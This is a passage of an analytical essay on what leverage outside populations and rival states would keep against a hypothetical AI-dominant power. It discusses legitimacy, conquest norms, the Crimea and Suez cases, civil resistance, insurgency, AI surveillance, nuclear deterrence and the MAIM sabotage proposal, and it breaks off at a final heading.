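### Why states comply

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is right. A ruler who relies on fear has to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, because people stop obeying when nobody is watching. Each use of force also causes resentment, which makes people less willing to obey next time. People who obey out of self-interest need less watching, but they leave as soon as somebody offers them more. Legitimacy takes longer to establish, but once people accept a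 rule as right, they mostly follow it out of habit. Legitimacy is particularly useful when a ruler needs judgement or enthusiasm from subordinates, as colonial officials did from their interpreters, because neither can be forced.

All three motives can produce the same behaviour, so counting how often states obey a rule doesn't reveal why they obey it. Leaders' own explanations are also unreliable. Hurd nevertheless thinks that fear and calculation poorly explain how much states take the rules of sovereignty for granted.

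In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) describes leadership as an exchange. The dominant state provides order, meaning some protection from violence, secure property and confidence that others will keep their promises. In return, subordinate states comply with its demands and regard them as rightful. The demands may cover only a few matters, such as alliances with other powers, or nearly everything, as in an empire.

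Lake reports that subordinate states in such relationships spend less on defence, trade more, and are more likely to get help from the dominant state in a crisis and to follow it into its wars. The first three effects mainly benefit the subordinates, while the fourth serves the dominant state, though often symbolically. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into the world wars, but many contributed little or nothing to the fighting. If Lake is right, dominant states have been willing to provide these benefits in return for support of little military use.

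Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, reply that acceptance follows strength. The British historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that dominant groups present their own interests as those of the whole community and have the means to make others believe it. The evidence for Lake's theory doesn't rule this out. A review of his later book notes that his measures of hierarchy include American military bases and dependence on trade. A realist would count both as signs of power. Goodhart (2021) observes that scholars often acknowledge that legitimacy matters but neglect to study it because it is hard to measure.

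Hurd accepts that many relationships now considered legitimate began with coercion, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy. But he argues that legitimacy, once it exists, works differently from force, whatever its origins. This defends the concept well but gives an outside population little reassurance, because if a conquered people's grandchildren will accept the conqueror anyway, the conqueror can wait for acceptance without offering much in return.

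### Conquest since 1945

Conquest used to be a normal way to acquire territory. After the war of 1870–71, Germany took most of Alsace-Lorraine and five billion francs from France, and the other powers respected the result. *Denying the Spoils of War* (O'Mahoney, 2018) traces how this changed. When Japan conquered Manchuria, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise the outcome, and the League of Nations followed in March. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states should never recognise territorial gains made by force.

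Many scholars credit this rule with a steep fall in conquest after 1945. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) disputes much of that account using a more complete set of cases. States did largely stop trying to conquer whole countries, but they tried to seize parts of countries far more often than earlier studies recognised. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often grabbed a small area and hoped its owner would not fight for it. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. Altman concludes that states avoid conquests likely to start a war but are still willing to change borders.

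On Altman's account, the main restraint on conquest is fear of war, which an AI-dominant power would have less reason to feel. The rule against conquest would restrain such a power only if its leaders cared about the rule. Altman has since extended his data for a book, which covers 175 attempts to seize territory between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises the book's finding that many of these attempts had to do with image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. A power that had no economic use for a territory might still want it for such reasons.

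O'Mahoney argues that refusing recognition does hardly any direct harm to an aggressor, and that governments do it to show one another that they still hold to the rule against aggression, which makes it easier to organise a response to the next violation. Governments also make exceptions. Britain and others recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in the 1930s to appease Italy. Most states recognised Bangladesh within months of India's invasion in 1971, partly because it had an elected government and India promised to withdraw its troops. In O'Mahoney's 21 cases, the most common obstacle to a joint refusal was doubt about whether the use of force counted as aggression. A power with capable lawyers and great influence over the news could presumably create such doubt.

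### What Crimea cost Russia

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexation by 100 votes to 11, but 58 countries abstained. Five years later, most states still did not recognise the annexation.

Sergei Guriev, then chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, estimated that the annexation of Crimea was costing Russia at least $30 billion a year, a little under 2% of its GDP (The Washington Times, 2019). The estimate included sanctions, subsidies to Crimea and lost investment. Guriev thought the economy could have grown nearly twice as fast in 2018 as the official 2.3%.

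Other states' refusal to recognise the annexation accounted for a small part of this cost. *A bottomless pit* (2014), from the Polish research centre OSW, reports that Russia expected to spend more than $2.5 billion a year on maintaining Crimea. It would have had to pay most of that even if everyone had recognised the annexation. The rest of the overall cost came largely from sanctions and investors' fears, and some of the heaviest sanctions were a response to the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Another Polish institute, PISM, blames the recession of 2015 partly on cheap oil and Russia's own embargo on Western food. The sanctions specific to Crimea, which supported the policy of non-recognition, forced Russia to increase its subsidies. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, stayed out of Crimea until 2023 for fear of sanctions.

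The costs may have made the annexation less popular. The share of Russians who thought it had done more good than harm fell from 67% at the end of 2014 to 39% in early 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Paying Price for Crimea Five Years After Annexation* (2019). But Russia kept Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

Russia evidently puts some value on recognition, because it has continued to ask for it. An American draft peace plan in November 2025 would have recognised Crimea as Russian in practice. A year later American and Russian envoys were discussing turning Crimea into a luxury resort, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Lenta.ru's *Стало известно о планах спецпосланника Трампа на Крым* (2026). If the United States stopped enforcing its sanctions, most other countries' refusal to grant recognition would harm Russia much less.

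### Suez and Budapest

Britain and France faced both hostile world opinion and financial pressure when they invaded Egypt in 1956, so opinion may not have caused their retreat. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal in July. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which then sent their own forces to retake the canal. On 2 November the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November, and the last British and French troops left before Christmas.

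Britain was also running short of dollars. It was spending its reserves to hold the pound at a fixed exchange rate, and in November it lost $279 million, more than a tenth of the total. With the canal blocked, it needed more dollars to buy oil from the Americas. The United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain agreed in December, and within days the IMF approved $1.3 billion in loans and credit.

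The Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest the same week, on 4 November, to crush the Hungarian uprising, and the General Assembly condemned it that day by 50 votes to 8. Soviet leaders, who did not need an American loan, ignored the vote and installed a government of their choice. France also fits this explanation. It had arranged its own IMF credit in October, and its government wanted to keep fighting after the British decided to stop.

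These comparisons suggest that financial pressure was the main reason Britain withdrew, though the Soviet Union had also threatened Britain and France with rockets, and the British public was bitterly divided. World opinion mattered mainly through its effect on Washington. President Eisenhower feared that newly independent countries would turn to the Soviet Union if the United States backed a colonial war. Those countries could not have forced Britain out by themselves, but the United States, on which Britain depended, wanted their favour.

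### What foreign publics think in 2026

The United States has recently lost much of its popularity abroad. The Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Its *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) reports that people in 25 of these countries viewed China more favourably than the United States. People in only six preferred the United States, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, according to The Standard's *China overtakes the United States in global favorability* (2026). These four countries have reasons to worry about Chinese power, and Japan and South Korea host large American forces.

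A year earlier, the two powers had been roughly level. Of the 24 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, eight preferred the United States and seven China (iNFOnews, *Global views of China and Xi improve*). Across 20 countries in the 2026 survey, 46% had a favourable view of China and 36% of the United States (Griffiths, 2026, *China now viewed more favourably than U.S. in 20 countries*). The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so their totals are not directly comparable, but the shift towards China is clear.

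Trust in the leaders of the United States and China was low. News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026) reports that a median of 23% of people had confidence in President Trump on world affairs, compared with 34% for Xi Jinping and 31% for Vladimir Putin. The American and Israeli war against Iran began during the interviews and may have affected the answers. The interviews ended a month before Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's leading models, so the results do not reflect reactions to the ban.

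### Does foreign opinion change what governments grant?

Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi (2012) used surveys from 58 countries to test whether public opinion of American foreign policy affected those countries' decisions in 2003. Where the public disliked that policy, governments committed far fewer troops to the war in Iraq, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wealth and military ties. Opinion had only small effects on votes in the UN General Assembly and on policy towards the International Criminal Court, probably because most voters notice when their country joins a war but pay little attention to a UN vote. The study covers one unusual year, and governments can influence opinion as well as follow it.

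Turkey was one of the countries where public opinion mattered most. The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north, and offered billions of dollars in aid. Nearly all Turks opposed the war. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained and the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. The refusal came from public opinion as much as from the government, but the United States had another route. The ships carrying an American division's equipment sailed to Kuwait instead, and American forces still took Baghdad three weeks after the invasion began.

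Security Council votes are easier to price. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rises by 59% when the country takes one of the council's temporary seats, and falls back when it leaves. For a typical developing country, that meant about an extra $16 million a year, or $45 million in years with important decisions. This is good evidence that the United States wanted these votes. But $45 million is a very small sum for the United States, and the aid goes through governments, which need not share it with their people.

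### Why two bidders are better than one

A small country can charge more for its support when two powers compete for it. Suppose its alignment is worth $10 billion a year to one power and $8 billion to a rival, mainly because each wants to keep the country away from the other. Siding with either costs the country $1 billion a year. The first power then has to offer about $8 billion to outbid the rival. If the rival collapses, the first power no longer has anyone to keep out, so the country's support may be worth only $2 billion to it. The country can then get at most $2 billion, and perhaps barely more than the $1 billion that covers its costs.

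Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies this kind of reasoning to "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China. South Korea, one such state, delays its commitments to gain time. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it also depends on American technology and protection. After Washington restricted exports of chip equipment in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Tran argues that too much American pressure could push South Korea towards China, while Chinese pressure could make it comply more fully with American controls.

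Singapore has built a reputation for providing AI audits and certificates to all sides. Outsiders rely on these because they can't tell how an advanced AI system works by inspecting it. India has used its connections with both Western and poorer countries to change the focus of AI negotiations, for example by shifting attention from security towards development when it chaired the G20 in 2023.

South Korea's waivers are the clearest concession in these cases. It is harder to say what Singapore or India obtained that it would not have had anyway, and Tran does not claim to prove that a country's position between the powers caused its influence. South Korea's gains were also fragile, since Washington announced in August 2025 that it would end the waivers and later replaced them with yearly permits.

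All three strategies depend on competition between the powers. South Korea could not threaten to drift towards China if China no longer mattered, and nobody would need Singapore to reassure rival powers if only one was left. The powers could also end the competition by agreeing to leave each other's regions alone. In *Chasing Yalta*, the former American ambassador Daniel Fried (2026) warns that recent talks between the United States and Russia may be leading towards such "spheres of influence."

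The end of the Cold War showed how quickly this kind of leverage can disappear. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, had received American aid for decades as an ally against communism, but Congress cut most of it off in 1990. Mobutu's subjects had gained little from his bargaining power, and the loss of such leverage had some benefits for people in countries like Zaire. Thad Dunning (2004) found that aid to African countries had a small positive effect on democracy after the Cold War but not before. Donors could now threaten to withdraw aid without driving a government toward the Soviet Union. Such threats help a population only if the donors want it to have a say in how it is governed.

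### Which benefits machines could replace

Much of what acceptance provides is a saving on enforcement, and broad automation would make enforcement cheaper.

| What acceptance provides | Value to an AI-dominant power under broad automation |
|---|---|
| Compliance without force | Lower, because machines could do the watching and policing |
| Bases and transit | Lower, because it could build other routes or seize a site cheaply |
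| Allies' money and troops | Very low |
| Title that foreign courts respect | Low unless it sells or keeps assets abroad |
| Goodwill of rival powers | Low for a single state, but higher between members of a bloc |
| Approval at home | Possibly high, as long as voters can remove leaders |
| The ruler's own wish for acceptance | Depends on the ruler |

In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, as well as more than 170,000 informers. At that ratio, watching a billion foreigners would take more than five million staff. AI systems could read and listen to far more than that many people could, at a small fraction of the cost. Hurd's point that force is bad at producing enthusiasm and careful judgement would also matter less if the ruler had machines to do the work that needs those qualities.

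An AI-dominant power might also use chatbots to persuade people abroad to accept its dominance. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result might not carry over here, because the chatbot mostly used accurate evidence against false beliefs, and people under foreign domination would have good reason to distrust the dominant power's chatbots. But Hurd defines legitimacy as a belief, so a power that could produce that belief by persuasion would have less need to earn it by treating people well.

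That leaves voters, rival powers and the ruler's own conscience or vanity. The first argument that these are enough is that a very rich power could easily afford to treat others decently. Lake's bargain requires the dominant state to provide order, which would cost such a power little. Hurd also quotes the sociologist Max Weber on the "generally observable need of any power" to justify itself. Sincere approval is also one of the few things that people can withhold and soldiers can't seize.

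The Congo is the best historical evidence for this view. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it from 1885 as a personal possession, and his title rested on recognition by other powers. His agents forced people to gather rubber by taking hostages and killing those who resisted. Missionaries, the British consul Roger Casement and the journalist E. D. Morel publicised the abuses, Britain and the United States put pressure on Belgium, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony from the king. The worst abuses declined because foreigners were ashamed of them; Congolese witnesses had supplied much of the evidence, but they had no vote in Belgium and could not cut off the king's income.

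But Leopold's rule over the Congo ended only in 1908, eighteen years after the first widely published denunciation, and perhaps millions of people had died by then. Forced labour continued under Belgian rule, and the Belgian parliament gave Leopold 50 million francs as a mark of gratitude. Belgium was also too small to ignore Britain, but an AI-dominant power could do so.

The power's own voters would therefore have to be the main check on how it treats foreigners, though *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will lose influence too. Even powerful voters may care little about foreigners or never learn what is happening to them. A ruler's wish for esteem can lead to annexing territory as easily as to treating the people there well, and a vain ruler might be satisfied with praise given out of fear.

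The second case seems stronger, because outsiders can't make a ruler care about their opinion. Withholding approval therefore gives them leverage only over a power that already wants it. Still, shame has sometimes made rulers less cruel, and it might again, particularly in a democracy with a free press.

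## Open resistance: studies of uprisings, insurgencies and deterrence

Almost any ruler wants to avoid losses, even one who doesn't want approval and so can't be shamed. People who have nothing to sell can still block roads, kill soldiers or, if they have the weapons, threaten cities. In principle, this gives them leverage even over a power that needs nothing from them. But unarmed uprisings have mostly succeeded by turning a government's own staff against it or by stopping work it relied on, and an AI-dominant power would have little to fear from either. The leverage of insurgents and nuclear-armed states depends less on whether the power needs them.

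### Success rates of uprisings

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, is the best-known comparison of armed and unarmed uprisings. They listed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a region. They classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly or entirely on methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, and counted any campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

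*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended by 2019. It counts a success only if it came within a year of the campaign's peak.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
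| Success, 2010–2019 only | under 34% | 8% |

Critics object mainly to how campaigns got onto the list. A peaceful movement that the police break up in its first month may leave hardly any records, so it is easier to miss than a failed revolt with a thousand dead. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such omissions affect the results of the longer book version, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The book's fullest regressions, which control for factors such as the target's power and how democratic it was, use only 134 campaigns. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Such campaigns do seem to be missing. Dworschak cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 omitted cases in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

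Dworschak also found that the book marked the effect of nonviolence as statistically significant in several models where it was significant only in combination with the number of participants. Combining the two makes some sense, because nonviolent campaigns are supposed to win by attracting more people, so a model that holds the number of participants constant removes part of nonviolence's effect. But a reader would easily have taken the marks to mean that nonviolence was significant on its own. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables.

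Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, conclude that comparisons between countries provide no clear evidence that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They add that nonviolence has not been shown to backfire. Chenoweth and Stephan replied in August with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong."

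Most of the violent campaigns came from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the data also leave out armed groups that the police crushed early, which makes violence look more successful than it was. The data do show a twofold difference, but these gaps make it weak evidence about what any particular armed movement would gain by disarming.

The recent decline in success rates matters more here. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, date it from 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010. That figure is far worse than the table suggests, but it covers only one kind of movement and may use a different definition of defeat. Part of the decline could also be an illusion, because the internet makes small failed protests easier to find.

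Chenoweth blames the movements more than the governments. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have relied on demonstrations, while earlier ones more often used strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence.

An outside population would probably do worse than these averages. Borbáth and Dollbaum report that Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that nonviolent campaigns by excluded or minority ethnic groups succeeded less often than others. *Resistance is Not Futile* argues in response that this finding depends on what the campaigns are compared with, since ethnicity can affect armed campaigns too. Secession is hard by either method. In the original data, four of 41 violent secession campaigns succeeded, and none of the nonviolent ones did.

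### Soldiers who refuse and workers who strike

The American theorist Gene Sharp argued in 1973 that a ruler's power comes entirely from other people's obedience, so the ruler loses that power if enough soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying.

Stephan and Chenoweth's figures give this some support. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces raised the odds of success relative to failure more than fourfold. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused to fire on the crowds that brought down Slobodan Milošević. Soldiers may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd or because they expect to stand trial if the government falls. They are also in less danger from unarmed protesters than from guerrillas, who might kill them even if they surrendered.

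However, nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to produce such defections, which surprised Stephan and Chenoweth. About 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections, so nearly half succeeded without them. Some of those may have succeeded because civil servants or business owners changed sides, which the data didn't record.

Strikes can work even when the army stays loyal or neutral. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin, and the army's commanders declined to fight them. Some 12 million Germans stopped work, and officials refused to carry out the new regime's orders. With nobody to run the trains or pay out money from the central bank, the regime collapsed within days.

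### When rulers could do without them

Three modern cases come close to testing what happens when a ruler needs its opponents less.

Bahrain's monarchy had recruited many of its police from Pakistan, Jordan, Yemen and Syria, while largely excluding the country's Shia majority from the security forces. When huge protests began in 2011, the police had few relatives in the crowd. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent more than a thousand troops and police. The government crushed the movement without large-scale defections.

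Israel employed more than 100,000 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza when the first intifada began in 1987. The uprising combined strikes and boycotts with stone-throwing and contributed to negotiations. But after attacks inside Israel in 1993, the government restricted Palestinians' entry and raised the number of permits for foreign workers, many of them Thai or Romanian, from about 10,000 to about 100,000 in three years. The restrictions hurt Palestinians much more than they hurt Israel.

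In Kosovo, Serbia dismissed more than 100,000 Albanians from their jobs after ending the province's autonomy. The Albanians responded peacefully, running their own schools and clinics and collecting their own taxes for most of the 1990s. This won them almost nothing, since the Serbian government had already chosen to manage without their work. Serbia made concessions only after an armed revolt and a NATO bombing campaign.

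The political scientist Ralph Summy argued in 1994 that the success of nonviolent resistance depends less on how ruthless the opponent is than on how much the opponent relies on the resisters. These cases fit that view, although each involved many other factors.

Under broad automation, an AI-dominant power would not need the outside population's labor, so strikes would give that population no leverage. The machines policing it would also have no relatives among the protesters. A few people would still give the machines orders, and some might refuse, but they would probably be citizens of the AI-dominant power who had never met the people they policed. A refusal by ten operators is also easier to deal with than one by ten thousand soldiers. AI systems could be built to disobey orders to kill civilians, but the power's government would have to want this.

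Unarmed protest could still work by causing outrage elsewhere. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, open support from a foreign state roughly tripled the odds of success against a repressive government, while international sanctions had no clear effect. Few states could give such support against an AI-dominant power, so protesters would have to rely mainly on that power's own voters.

### Why mechanised armies lost to insurgents

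Insurgents can hurt an occupier even if it wants only quiet from them. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and finds that governments defeated insurgents about 80% of the time before the end of the First World War but only about 40% of the time afterwards. This decline is odd because armies became vastly more powerful over the same period.

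Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanization makes armies worse at defeating insurgents. A nineteenth-century army marched on foot and got much of its food from the countryside, so its soldiers dealt with villagers every day and learned to tell insurgents from civilians. A modern army brings its fuel and food by truck, lives behind walls and sees the villages from its vehicles. It learns less about the villagers, so it attacks the wrong people, which helps the insurgents recruit. In the data, governments were more likely to lose if they had more vehicles per soldier, were foreign occupiers, or faced opponents who had help from abroad.

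Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had few vehicles and patrolled largely on foot, gathered better information and did better against the insurgents than the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division. This is a small test, since it covers only two divisions, which had different commanders and operated in different cities.

The longer historical comparison has another weakness, because armies adopted trucks in the same century that colonised peoples gained nationalism, newspapers and foreign weapons. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, disputes explanations based on how armies are built or how motivated their opponents are, and looks instead to the colonial origins of the wars. Nineteenth-century empires also had many local allies, including those who served in the colonial police and armies.

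Van Wie, an American infantry officer, and Jacob Walden ran a more direct test in Iraq, using monthly data on the mix of forces in each district from 2004 to 2008. Mechanised units were associated with fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Van Wie suggests that crews behind armour have time to check a target, while exposed soldiers shoot back at once.

Van Wie thinks how an army uses its forces matters more than how many vehicles it has. In 2006 an armoured brigade arrived in Ramadi, where insurgents were making close to 100 attacks a day. It cleared districts with tanks, then set up 12 small outposts and sent out more foot patrols. Violence fell steadily over nine months, with help from Iraqi forces and tips from local people. The brigade could still learn about the city while using tanks, but its soldiers had to get out and talk to people.

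A robot army would be the most mechanised ever built, and it would lack the contact with local people that soldiers get by eating local food or meeting village headmen. If Lyall and Wilson are right that mechanised forces failed because they lacked the information such contact provides, an automated occupation would do badly unless its machines could gather that information themselves.

### Can surveillance replace informers?

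An occupier can usually destroy any fighter it can identify, but fighters look like everyone else. Their neighbours know who they are and can keep quiet, which gives the neighbours leverage even if they lose their jobs.

A machine would have to be very accurate to replace them. Suppose a territory of 20 million people has 20,000 insurgents, and a system correctly flags 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 19,800 insurgents and about 200,000 innocent people, so only 9% of the people it flagged would be insurgents. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 innocent people, about 91% of the people it flagged would be insurgents.

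Killing civilians by mistake can lead to more attacks on an occupier, so it has reason to avoid such mistakes even if it doesn't care about the victims. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) found that insurgent attacks in an Iraqi district rose after coalition forces killed civilians there and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Residents seem to have punished whichever side did the killing, presumably in part by deciding whom to inform on.

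The best evidence that AI can suppress unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues. They matched about 3 million government contracts with reports of protests, and found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. People protest more on fine days, but fine weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more of the technology. This is fairly convincing, though those places may have tightened control in other ways at the same time.

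Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they got digital surveillance systems. Arrests of activists and spending on public security went up, and the provision of public goods went down. Xu argues that a government that can't tell its opponents from everyone else has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify its opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. An occupier with such surveillance may likewise have less reason to provide roads and schools to the population it controls.

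China's surveillance has still required large numbers of people. In Xinjiang, where the government has built perhaps the world's most intrusive system, it advertised about 90,000 new police jobs in a single year and sent more than a million officials to stay with local families. Cameras did not prevent the November 2022 protests against covid restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, and police used phone records and cameras to track down some of the protesters.

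Evidence from wars is more mixed. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015) found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded. Phones let an army listen in, but they also let residents report a bomb without being seen, so informers may explain the fall as much as surveillance does.

American drones over Pakistan's border region watched suspects for days before killing them. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi (2016) found that militant attacks declined in areas where strikes took place. Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter found that strikes led to more terrorism across the country. To separate cause from effect, they used windy days, when drones fly less. Both results could be true if fighters moved elsewhere and the killings brought in recruits. The Taliban won in Afghanistan even though the United States had drones, fingerprint databases and almost twenty years to defeat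 them.

Gaza is the most heavily watched territory in which an army has used AI to choose targets. Israel had monitored it for years with cameras, drones and intercepted calls, but Hamas still launched a surprise attack on 7 October 2023. The magazine *+972* reported that in the war that followed, a system called Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. It also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target, and that the army knew around 10% of the identifications were wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

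AI evidently let Israel strike far more targets than its analysts could otherwise have found, but it did not reveal everything. Of the 251 hostages taken to Gaza, Israeli forces rescued only eight alive, while far more came home through negotiated exchanges. Israel also still wanted local collaborators, and in June 2025 it acknowledged that it was supporting armed clans in Gaza that opposed Hamas.

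So far, AI has made informers more productive without replacing them. An AI-dominant power could go much further by putting sensors in every street, having AI follow every conversation, and offering money to anyone it could see was in debt. Nobody has tried to hide an insurgency from surveillance like that. Tunnels and whispered conversations might still work for small groups, but a movement that has to recruit thousands of strangers would find it very difficult to stay hidden.

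### Drones and AI on the weaker side

Rebels can also buy machines. In Myanmar, resistance groups fitted cheap commercial drones with explosives, which helped them capture towns and hundreds of army posts in late 2023. Their advantage lasted about a year, until the army bought jammers and more drones than the rebels had, largely from China. The army then retook several towns in 2025, helped by Chinese pressure on some of the rebels.

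The Houthis in Yemen did better. From November 2023 they attacked shipping in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and traffic through the Suez Canal roughly halved. The United States spent more than $1 billion bombing them for seven weeks in 2025, then accepted a truce that covered American ships but not Israel. However, the Houthis had Iranian weapons, and the damage was limited because ships could go around Africa.

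In the invented mining territory from the discussion of conquest, the occupier gained $21 billion a year if each of its 400,000 robot guards cost $10,000 a year. If rebels destroyed a tenth of the guards every year, and each cost $50,000 to replace, the occupier would lose only $2 billion a year. To wipe out the whole gain, rebels would have to destroy 420,000 robots a year, which is more than the entire force, or stop 70% of the mining. Attacking what the occupier came for is much more effective than attacking its guards, at least where the target is a mine or a pipeline that is hard to protect. If the occupier only wanted to keep the territory quiet, rebels would have no such target.

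Insurgencies are far more effective against human soldiers, because voters mind when soldiers die. The United States left Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in one battle in 1993, but would very likely have stayed if it had lost 18 robots instead. If rebels attacked the dominant power's civilians, as Gartzke suggests they might, its voters could care more about the conflict, but they seem just as likely to support harsher measures as withdrawal.

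AI models that anyone can download would help the weaker side plan, translate, hack, and steer drones through jamming. But AI would also help defenders shoot the drones down, and the dominant power would by definition have the better AI systems. It might also control the supply of chips, motors and batteries, which few rebels can make themselves.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence doesn't require informers or cooperation from the other side's soldiers. A state deters an attack if the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain, even after striking first. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the eight besides the United States have about two-fifths of the world's people. In January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads, France 290 and North Korea around 50.

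AI might help an attacker find and destroy all of these states' weapons at once. We can estimate how effective such an attack would have to be by assuming that every warhead has the same chance of being destroyed, independently of the others.

| Warheads | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 8% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |
| 300 | 95% | practically zero |
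| 300 | 99% | 5% |

If missile defences also stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance of escaping all retaliation from a 50-warhead arsenal would rise from 8% to 78% in the first row. The assumption that warheads survive independently of one another may be wrong. For example, a flaw in the command system could disable every missile at once, or the attacker could miss every submarine because it was mistaken about where they hide.

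Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making arsenals easier to destroy. But RAND researcher Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI would help states hide and deceive as well as search. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). An attacker would have to track submarines and mobile launchers, disrupt communications and stop whatever survived, all at once and with no chance to rehearse. States that feared such an attack could build more weapons or hide them better.

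Their argument is persuasive about the next several years, especially for Russia and China. It is less reassuring about a power whose economy has grown many times larger than everyone else's and that can afford hundreds of thousands of interceptors. Small arsenals would presumably lose their deterrent value first. Leaders would also have to trust the technology before they risked losing a city, and doubt alone might restrain them for a long time.

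### Threatening a rival's AI projects

States could also try to stop a rival from becoming dominant at all. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they would. They expect a state that sees a rival approaching overwhelming AI superiority to treat this as a threat to its survival and sabotage the rival's AI project. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference and escalate to open attacks on data centres. Since every leading state could do this to the others, none could safely race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

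A threat to sabotage a rival's AI should be more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because the state making it would benefit from carrying it out. Delaying the rival's AI preserves the balance of power, while destroying a city after losing a war gains nothing.

The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Progress in AI is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it is gradual and much of it happens in software. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued that states watching data centres might miss an important advance in algorithms, or attack because of one that never happened. In the same year, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the threat would be credible and stabilising. An attack on American data centres could start the war it was supposed to prevent, and the United States could disperse its computers or put them underground.

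Sabotage also does no more than delay the leader. A year's delay may be worth the risk if the rival uses it to catch up or to negotiate limits. But if the leader rebuilds behind better defences, the rival will have used up its best chance. And sabotage works only before a power becomes dominant, since afterwards that power's defences would presumably be too strong.

Only China, Russia and perhaps a handful of other states with strong cyber forces could make such a threat, and they would do so in their own interests. If the threat led Washington and Beijing to share control of advanced AI, most of the world's people would live under two dominant powers instead of one. Those people might still benefit, since two powers can compete for their support.

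### Who holds the threat, and what it can win

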